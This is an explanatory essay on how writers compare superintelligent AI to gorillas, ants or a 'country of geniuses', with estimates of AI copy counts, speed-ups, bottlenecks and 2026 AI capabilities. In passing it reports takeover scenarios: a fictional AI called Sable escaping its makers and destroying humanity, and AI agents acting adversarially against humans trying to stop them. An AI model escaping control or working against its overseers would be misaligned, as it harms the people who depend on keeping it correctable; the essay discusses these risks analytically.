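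Yudkowsky had to use fictional examples for the right-hand end of the line. He chose a brain the size of a planet and Deep Thought, Douglas Adams's computer, which deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone connects its data banks. He admits that arguing from such examples is a fallacy, but defends using them because people who have never imagined a mind greater than Einstein's may assume that there can't be one.

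### Gorillas, ants and a digital species

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, turned Bostrom's remark about gorillas into "the gorilla problem". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his account, in which the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the human lineage about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's point is that the weaker species produced the stronger one.

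Russell also compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of aliens to convey urgency. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls asking an audience at a London art gallery to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He said there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". In a later talk, he showed humanity's reply to the aliens as an out-of-office email. Russell acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because people have some say over AI.

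People take an interest in gorillas and pay to protect them, but few do the same for ants. In *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?* (2025), an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, Yudkowsky said that people who build a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be want the skyscraper and aren't trying to kill the ants. This answers the common objection that a machine would have no reason to hate anyone, since the builders don't hate the ants either.

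The ant comparison also has implications that Yudkowsky doesn't want. Ants as a whole are thriving, even though people build skyscrapers. Unlike the ants, people own the building site and can read the plans. Builders also don't expect ants to resist, whereas *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes AI agents in an adversarial relationship with humans who are trying to stop them.

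Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also take images from biology in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but mostly to explain what an AI might want rather than how capable it would be. They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't choose the systems' motives. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, covers the same idea under the name "alien drives".

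In a TED talk in April 2024, soon after becoming head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman said that AI was best understood as "something like a new digital species". He asked the audience not to take this too literally, and predicted that people would come to see AI systems as companions. The Economist's review of Bostrom's book had used the word more cautiously, saying that introducing "a second intelligent species" deserved hard thinking. The word suggests that AI is new and separate from humans, but does not indicate whether it will be a companion or a rival.

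### From the limits of the brain to the ceiling on machines

All these comparisons rest on the claim that machines could far exceed the best humans. The usual argument for it goes like this:

1. Human minds vary widely in what they can do, although every one of them runs on about three pounds of tissue and 20 watts of power.
2. Machines don't have those limits.
3. The ceiling on intelligence may therefore lie far above the best human.

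The first premise seems to contradict Yudkowsky's drawing, in which the human range is tiny. The two are compatible if small differences in the design of human brains produce large differences in results. Small improvements in design would then bring large gains. But some of the variation in results comes from outside the brain. Einstein would have discovered no physics if he had grown up alone in a forest, and Carlsmith notes that one uneducated person without help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The width of the human range is also weak evidence of how far above it AI could go, just as nobody could work out the top speed of an aircraft by comparing slow runners with fast ones.

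Yudkowsky adds that people use their brains badly. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, and nobody has nearly that many. This illustrates how much room for improvement there might be, but it assumes that insights can follow one another without reading, failed attempts or experiments in between.

The second premise has the strongest evidence. Carlsmith lists the physical limits of the brain and takes several comparisons with computers from Bostrom. The power figure given below for machines is typical of a large AI data centre.

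| | Human brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals or clock cycles per second | Some hundreds at most | About 2 billion | About 10 million |
| Speed of signals | Some hundreds of metres per second | 300 million metres per second | About a million |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of megawatts | About 10 million |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse | |

These figures describe a machine's parts, not its thinking. A model needs billions of calculations to produce a word, so Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even the higher figure is only 1/100,000 of the ratio of ten million in the first row. Machines also have limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

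The conclusion is the hardest part to test. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. That is a good reply to anyone who calls superintelligence impossible, but it doesn't show how far the brain could be surpassed or whether anyone will find an arrangement that does so.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers the view that machines will level off near human ability overall, because for each activity machines do better, people will still do another better. It answers that this view gets harder to defend as machines surpass people at more activities, and that only a parochial person would put Einstein at the far right of the scale of intelligence. The first point is evidence, but the second only restates Yudkowsky's drawing.

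Other objections are easier to dismiss. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody, offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It works because similar arguments about intelligence sound respectable but are obviously wrong when applied to size. The parody can rebut bad objections, but it doesn't make superintelligence any more likely, because people have seen machines larger than humans, such as cranes, and in 2017 nobody had seen a superintelligence.

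### Amodei and the "Machine God"

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a modest image compared with a brain the size of a planet. In 2026 a writer on an online forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers argued that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence. The writer defined this belief as holding that intelligence beyond the human level would give a system far more power to steer the world, and that people could in practice build such a system. The writer relied mainly on Amodei's public remarks since 2013, along with second-hand reports from Anthropic employees. On a panel in 2017, for example, Amodei suggested that people might need only machines that do particular engineering tasks, not one that decides how to organise society.

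Amodei came closest to confirming this in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), a New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than "the 100 million geniuses" at problems such as those in biology. He said the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but in the real world a mind has to try things out and comply with the law on new medicines. He found talk of using "a moon of computation" to make a god a little sensationalistic.

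Forum members objected that Amodei had stopped at an arbitrary point. Nothing in physics makes a Nobel Prize winner's level of intelligence special, so it would be an odd coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful just above the level evolution happened to reach. This is a good objection to the view that minds can't get much better than the best human ones, but Amodei thinks better minds would run into the same delays. Whether he is right depends on the marginal returns to intelligence.

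Amodei's defenders replied that a country of geniuses is already a superintelligence. They are right by Bostrom's definition, which speed and numbers can satisfy even if no single copy is much better in kind. The forum writer answered that the post had meant something stronger, and asked for a better name for the idea that a vast advantage in intelligence could very quickly produce results that look like magic. By then, the dispute was partly about the word "superintelligence" and otherwise mostly about how much the rest of the world would slow a superintelligence down.

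Later in the interview, Amodei suggested that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars, build automated factories and found its own society. He said Anthropic was trying instead to improve human society at a humane pace. The country of geniuses is therefore partly a design goal, and anyone who treats it as a forecast has to explain why all other developers would also choose to stop at that level.

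Amodei's image of mice fighting humans is consistent with his doubts about the Machine God, because it describes war, and weapons can be used without clinical trials.

### Cats, emus and dinosaurs

People who compare humans to gorillas or ants assume that the cleverer side ends up in control. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, attacked that assumption in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that Stephen Hawking couldn't get an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood the cat. Ceglowski also recalled that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to the emus that were damaging farms in the 1930s.

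Both stories are useful replies to people who treat intelligence as a magic power, but each concerns a single contest. Hawking could have asked someone else to lift the cat. The emus outlasted the soldiers, but their future still depends on what Australians decide, and Russell's comparison requires only that dependence.

Carlsmith's doubts about the species comparison are harder to answer. He calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough to give one species control over another. Humans may owe their position as much to accumulated culture and technology as to intelligence. That is less reassuring for AI, because a model trained on human writing starts out with a good deal of human culture. People can also control much of how they build AI,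 whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it. Russell also rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines. He wrote in 2022 that there would be no one moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence", and that by the time AI was fully general, direct comparisons with humans would be meaningless. A person can therefore accept the gorilla comparison and still reject Yudkowsky's placement of intelligence on a single line.

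In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the whole discussion starts too late. He complains that Yudkowsky told Klein what superintelligence would do to people without explaining how anyone would build it. He compares this to a speaker lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why anyone expected to clone one.

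Newport is right that the ant comparison assumes the gap it illustrates. It describes what happens to ants once there are builders, but gives no reason to expect any. But a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied in the comments under Newport's article. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the dinosaur, the researcher argued, and the sceptics among them said it would take 15 years instead of five, people *should* discuss fences. Newport's claim that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations is also out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

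Another critic disputes the idea that a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding. The critic argues that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so a proof that nobody could ever follow would be noise. On this view, AI will be faster than people, have more memory and run in many copies, but people will still be able to understand how it thinks. The critic still sees a danger, because familiar mistakes made at enormous speed could be disastrous.

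This may well be true in principle, but "enough time" can be longer than anyone has. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof required checking well over a thousand cases. Each was simple enough to explain, but there were too many for people to check by hand. Understanding also gives little protection, since a beginner will still lose to a chess grandmaster who can explain every move to them afterwards.

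### Danger without a list of abilities

The gorilla comparison is about who decides what happens to whom, so a listener can grasp it without knowing anything about what the stronger party can do. This is why comparisons with something beyond understanding convey danger so well. A speaker who wants to convey abilities has to compare AI with something whose abilities the listener already knows. Someone who imagines being a gorilla doesn't learn whether or when AI could cure a disease or run a factory.

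Yudkowsky treats this ignorance as part of his argument. In Time magazine in 2023, he compared humanity facing a superhuman AI with a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program much stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but nobody at the child's level can predict its moves, because a child who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish. The reasoning is sound for chess, where the rules define winning and Stockfish has a long record of wins. A superintelligence has no record yet, so the reader has to assume its strength.

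The ant comparison also gives officials little to work with. A security adviser can ask what 50 million geniuses might do about weapons or trade, but the only conclusion to draw from the ant comparison is that nobody should build such an AI, which is roughly what Yudkowsky recommends.

When speakers don't specify an AI's abilities, listeners tend to imagine them from films and novels. Amodei complained in January that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Supplying the details has drawbacks too. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Many readers, including some who shared the pair's fears, thought the story was one of the book's weaker parts.

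Yudkowsky had faced the same difficulty in 2008, when he wanted to show how much a superintelligence could work out from very little evidence. He expected that if he described one in a box, looking through a webcam, readers would imagine a ghost that didn't know how to interpret a picture. So he wrote about a civilisation that included thousands of Einsteins, thinking for decades.

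## Whether counting minds measures capability

Yudkowsky's thousands of Einsteins and Amodei's country of geniuses both express what a machine can do as a number of people. Multiplication and division are enough to work out that number for a data centre, but predicting what the people would achieve is much harder, because a cure or a new chip also takes experiments, materials and time.

### From chips to workers

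The number of copies of a model that a company can run equals the total output of its computers divided by the output of one copy. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, works through an example by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy:

1. Davidson assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 115 days, so its chips did about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second.
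2. He estimated that GPT-4 needs about 10¹² calculations to produce one token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.
3. The same chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second.
4. He counted 10 tokens a second as one copy working at human speed, which gives 300,000 copies.

The result is large because training a model takes far more computation than running it, and the company still has the chips when training ends.

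In 2024, Amodei wrote of millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Their equivalent in full-time workers is the number of copies multiplied by their speed and their working hours, both relative to a person's. On the lowest reading, one million copies work ten times as fast as a person for 168 hours a week instead of 40, which is equivalent to 1,000,000 × 10 × 168/40, or 42 million full-time workers. At 100 times human speed, the same copies are equivalent to 420 million.

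In the January 2026 version, Amodei imagines 50 million people who think ten times as fast as everyone else. If they never rest, they are equivalent to 2.1 billion full-time workers, which is more than half the world's workforce and 50 times the 2024 figure of 42 million. Because 42 million is close to 50 million, the 50 million may already include the speed advantage, in which case multiplying by ten counts it twice.

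Some other writers' estimates are higher than Amodei's and some are lower. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expects one company to run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Karnofsky estimated that his several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The last column below assumes that every copy works 168 hours a week.

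| Estimate | Copies | Speed | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 300,000 | Human | 1.3 million |
| Steinhardt, for a model of 2030 | 1.5 million | Human | 6.3 million |
| Amodei (2024), lowest reading | 1 million | 10 times human | 42 million |
| Dean, for late 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human | 210 million |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Several hundred million | Human | Over 1 billion |
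| Amodei (January 2026) | 50 million | 10 times human | 2.1 billion |

The meaning of "human speed" varies between rows. Steinhardt uses 380 words a minute, an estimate of how fast people think. By that standard, GPT-4 in April 2023 was about as fast as a person. Dean's figures imply 600 words a minute. Amodei compares AI with human reading and writing, which are slower than thinking. At 400 words a page, his 20 seconds for writing a page come to 1,200 words a minute, only about three times Steinhardt's thinking speed. On that basis, the 42 million workers become 13 million.

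A company also has to choose between running more copies of a model and running them faster. On 1,000 of the chips that Dean expects in 2027, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but together they produce only 7 percent as much text. No data centre could therefore match a description that combines the largest possible number of copies with the highest possible speed.

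### What companies could already run in 2025

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made the same kind of count for real hardware. They estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, then tried to convert tokens into an equivalent number of people.

The number of people GPT-5 is said to equal depends on the method of comparison. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million people. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They also mention an older method, which divides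 a company's computing power by that of a human brain and gives about 100,000.

OpenAI has bought a lot more computing power since then. The figure of 7 million was based on OpenAI having the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million in total by the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its computing that year to serve users. Half of that total, 870,000, could run about 13 million digital workers at the same rate. Five leading developers, including OpenAI, had the equivalent of about 6.1 million. If the others also used half to serve users, the five could run about 45 million digital workers.

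That is surprisingly close to Amodei's 50 million. But these workers are split among five competing companies and can do only what the models of 2025 could do. The estimate is also very uncertain, with the top of its range nearly a thousand times the bottom.

Raw token totals are a worse guide. Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* (May 2026). At 240,000 tokens a day per person, that would equal about 440 million people. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected to an earlier total because it mostly reflects computing effort, not practical value. A model that reads a long report to answer a one-line question processes many tokens but may save its user only a few minutes.

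Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation to let it reason for longer before it answers. The first system that matches a Nobel Prize winner might need so much computing power that its owner could run only a few copies. The number of ordinary digital workers a company can run is therefore a poor guide to how many geniuses it could run.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

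An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots are low, because more pilots add little while the number of planes stays the same. Amodei proposes to ask the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that limit what more of it can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
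- The need for data. Particle physicists already have more theories than measurements to choose between them, so cleverer physicists might not do much better without a bigger accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even enormous computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from people. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
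- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

Of the limits on what AI can do, only physical laws are permanent. AI might design cell experiments that replace slow animal tests, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects AI to run into limits constantly at first and to find ways around many of them later.

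Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The forecast relies on speeding up a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several such discoveries, and because many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

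CRISPR is good evidence that the lack of an idea can delay a discovery by decades. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because Amodei chose his examples from successes, and a discovery that needed only an insight makes a better story than one that depended on a new instrument.

A century of progress is at least a unit that readers can check. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year and concludes that human scientists are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in fifty years and 87 percent in a hundred. His suggested reduction of 95 percent or more therefore goes somewhat beyond the trend, even if a full century of progress happens in the decade.

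### The part that can't be sped up

Suppose that a share *s* of a project is waiting that no amount of thinking can shorten, and that AI does everything else *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the time it used to take. Dividing one by that gives the overall gain, a result that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

For example, a ten-year project might include two years of unavoidable waiting. If AI does the other eight years of work 100 times faster, that work takes about a month. The project still takes two years and one month, so it is only 4.8 times faster.

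| Share that can't be sped up | Rest done 10 times faster | Rest done 100 times faster | Rest done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 9% | 5.5 times | 10.1 times | 11 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A tenfold gain at 100 times human speed is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most about 9 percent of the project, or 11 months in a ten-year project. Amodei thinks that trials of a drug that works very well could take about a year, pointing out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. One year of waiting in ten gives a speed-up of about nine, just short of his claim. But that year leaves no time for the animal experiments that come before the trials, or for a first drug that fails.

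Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, goes much further and expects 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, an average speed-up of 200 times. For a ten-year project to finish 200 times faster, it could include no more than 18 days of waiting, even if thinking took no time.

The formula applies to one project, but a crowd can also run more projects at once. This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. Ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, with thousands of projects in each, while a single year may leave time for only one round, in which almost everything would have to work the first time.

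### Researchers who repeat each other's work

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office. Because they had worked on the same invention, together they produced less than twice what one of them would have produced alone. Economists who study growth account for such duplication by assuming that the output of *N* researchers working in parallel is proportional to *N* raised to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much.

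Speed doesn't have this drawback, since one very fast researcher doesn't need to rediscover her own results. The count of full-time workers is the same for a million copies at ten times human speed as for ten million at human speed. If output scales with the number of copies to the power of 0.5, the smaller, faster group would produce about three times as much. Dean expects AI companies to start moving towards fewer, faster copies in 2028, partly because each additional copy will add less than the one before.

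Even bold forecasts imply large losses of this kind. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Going from 10,000 researchers to 100 million would multiply their number by 10,000 but the speed of progress by only ten. Speed would therefore grow as the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.25, although some of the loss would come from a shortage of chips for experiments.

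Duplicated work reduces the value of each additional researcher, but never to zero. Waiting is a stricter limit because it caps the total gain, however many researchers are added.

### How much the crowd would achieve

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think that growth in numbers will overwhelm such losses. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They point out that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while each year the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these two AI trends could make the "AI population" 25 times larger every year.

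If that growth continued for two years after AI systems matched the world's human researchers, their research effort would be 625 times larger. Even if duplicated work meant that output grew only as the square root of effort, output would be 25 times larger. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the trends last and that the AI systems don't spend most of their time waiting.

MacAskill and Moorhouse convey what such a decade would be like by replaying the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This comparison is more informative than a country of geniuses in one respect, because it includes the people who can't speed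 up.

They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development to speed up less. Amodei's tenfold forecast covers medicine as well as biology, so part of it concerns drug development, one of the harder cases. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also projects that physical research and development will advance proportionally less than digital work by 2030.

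Economists who stress bottlenecks treat thinking and physical work as complements, like Amodei's pilots and planes. However quickly the supply of thinking grows, each addition is worth less until physical work catches up. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* applies this argument even to AI research, because running an AI researcher uses the same chips that experiments need. The article argues that a company should run zero copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human researcher's.

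Zero seems too low, since a copy could also find the bug that would have ruined an expensive experiment. But the problem is real, and supporters of rapid progress allow for it too. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the leading company will use 35 percent of its computing power for experiments and only 6 percent for running AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too little for experiments.

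François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI capability, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound in posts quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He thinks even smart people haven't individually reached the bound, which leaves room for better minds, but he gives no figure for how much better they could be.

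Other people think Amodei's limits are too strict. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that AI couldn't speed up or avoid the bottlenecks, when it would do many times more intellectual work than civilisation has done on any topic. Another suggested that better minds could learn more from each observation, and that humanoid robots could make experiments at least ten times faster. Some of the proposed shortcuts, such as nanotechnology, don't exist yet. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance that such technologies would arrive within five to ten years of powerful AI.

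| View | Expected gain | What holds the crowd back |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | More than tenfold across technology | Slow experiments in some fields, and the pace of human decisions |
| Amodei | At least tenfold in biology | Experiments that have to follow one another |
| Inference Magazine | None in AI research, unless the copies have better ideas than people | Chips for experiments |
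| LessWrong commenters | Possibly far more than Amodei expects | Limits that better minds might get around |

The disagreement is mostly about the quality of the minds, not their number. In the ten-year project with two years of waiting, increasing the speed of thought from 100 times human speed to a million times would raise the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 5. If better-designed experiments cut the waiting to six months, the speedup at 100 times human speed would be 17. More copies can test more ideas at once, but knowing which experiments to skip depends on how good each researcher is, which a head count doesn't measure.

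The number of minds at the start would matter even less if AI systems could improve themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If those returns are high, a small group of AIs doing research could soon become much more capable, though Amodei expects the other limits he describes to weaken the effect.

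### A million copies of one model

Copies of one model have all had the same training, unlike the inhabitants of a real country, who have had different teachers, jobs and arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each had a million copies of one to three models, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was talking about values, but copies of a model would also tend to make the same mistakes.

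Statisticians can estimate how much this resemblance reduces the benefit of averaging a group's judgements, for example to make a forecast. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, then *N* members are equivalent to 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*) independent ones. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with shared error in place of work that must be done in sequence. A million copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges at a correlation of 0.1, and to about two at 0.5.

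For many tasks, such as writing a formal proof, a computer can check the answer, so only one of a million attempts has to succeed, and the failures waste only computing time. Copies of a model can try different approaches because its word choices are partly random. Similarity between copies does the most harm where nobody can easily check the result, as in judging whether a new drug is safe or a military plan is sound.

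Copies also have to keep track of one another. If each of a million copies wrote a one-page report every day, a copy that read a page every two seconds would need 23 days to get through one day's reports. The copies would need summaries, departments and managers, like any large organisation. Unlike with human staff, though, a developer can combine what many copies have learned and give it to all of them. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies learning in parallel would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day.

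OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but the evidence on how productive such teams are is less impressive. In September 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz discussed figures OpenAI had published about its own research, in which a 40-fold increase in computing spending yielded three times as many hours of work. People also intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggested.

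If output grew as a power of spending, a threefold gain for 40 times the money would correspond to an exponent of 0.3. Some of the money may have paid for harder tasks or longer reasoning, so this figure doesn't cleanly measure the effects of duplication or coordination. But it is far below the exponent of 1 behind the 42 million, which assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work.

The need for human help also limits the size of a team. A top OpenAI researcher now directs four agents at once, according to Tunguz. At that rate, a million copies would need 250,000 supervisors, about 25 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. In 2023 Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model might still need human direction every few hours. Amodei's head count avoids this problem because, by his definition, it applies only once AI systems can work alone for weeks.

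### Which parts of the comparison hold up

The arithmetic supports the number of inhabitants in Amodei's country fairly well. A large AI company could realistically run millions of copies at once, and the hardware that five companies had at the end of 2025 could support tens of millions of worker-equivalents. The copies could also realistically work much faster than a person if the company ran fewer of them.

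Read literally, the January 2026 essay implies the equivalent of 2.1 billion full-time workers. At the conversion rate Denain and colleagues used, that would require about 144 million H100 chips for serving alone, while Dean expects the world to have the equivalent of 100 million by the end of 2027. Cheaper models could close that gap, since running costs have been falling about tenfold a year, but the figure shouldn't be read as a description of one data centre in 2027.

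None of these head counts implies tenfold progress. Such progress is plausible in mathematics and much of software, where researchers can test an idea on a computer within hours. In medicine, it depends on how far better experiments and faster trials can shorten the wait for results. If trials still limit the speed of progress, doubling the country from 50 million geniuses to 100 million, as Amodei did between January and June, would hardly change when a cure arrives.

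## Whether "genius" describes the systems of 2026

No AI system of December 2026 fully meets Amodei's definition of powerful AI. The best ones have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which sounds like the hardest part of the definition, but the best score on a test of paid freelance work is still below half.

| Property | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | True in mathematics, but the evidence is thinner elsewhere |
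| 2. A remote worker's tools, used with more skill than any human | Partly met | Models have the tools but often use them worse than a professional |
| 3. Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Hours and sometimes days, mainly in software |
| 4. Controls physical equipment through a computer | Met | Models can write and run the control software |
| 5. Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | The hardware exists, but agents finish tasks only several times faster than people |
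| 6. Copies work separately or together | Partly met | They work well separately, but large teams are inefficient |

### New mathematics

Amodei's first example of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner is proving unsolved theorems. AI systems did this several times in 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture says that the number of pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs than the conjecture allows. The Decoder reported the same month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

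The human contribution was larger in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that month). *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, that is about four years of full-time reading. Nobody had to read it, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A version more than 200 times shorter followed within a week.

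On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a type of well-behaved transformation, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of that space, other than the part containing only zero, into itself. The paper gives a counterexample. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

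Most people would call a mathematician who had done any one of these things a genius, so in mathematics the word is fair. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and failed attempts do little harm. People had also supplied the questions and spent decades establishing that they were worth answering.

The evidence is more mixed in Amodei's other fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but calls it bad at software engineering, one of those fields. Nothing comparable to the Riemann proof exists for "extremely good novels", another of Amodei's examples.

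### Ordinary paid work

The second property covers tools such as a mouse, a keyboard and internet access, all of which current models can use. But Amodei adds that powerful AI uses them with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world", and the systems of 2026 are far from that level.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of this. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, so 2.5 percent is six projects. The commenter adds that 45.6 percent of failures were below professional standard, and another 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed files.

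On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. It reported about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

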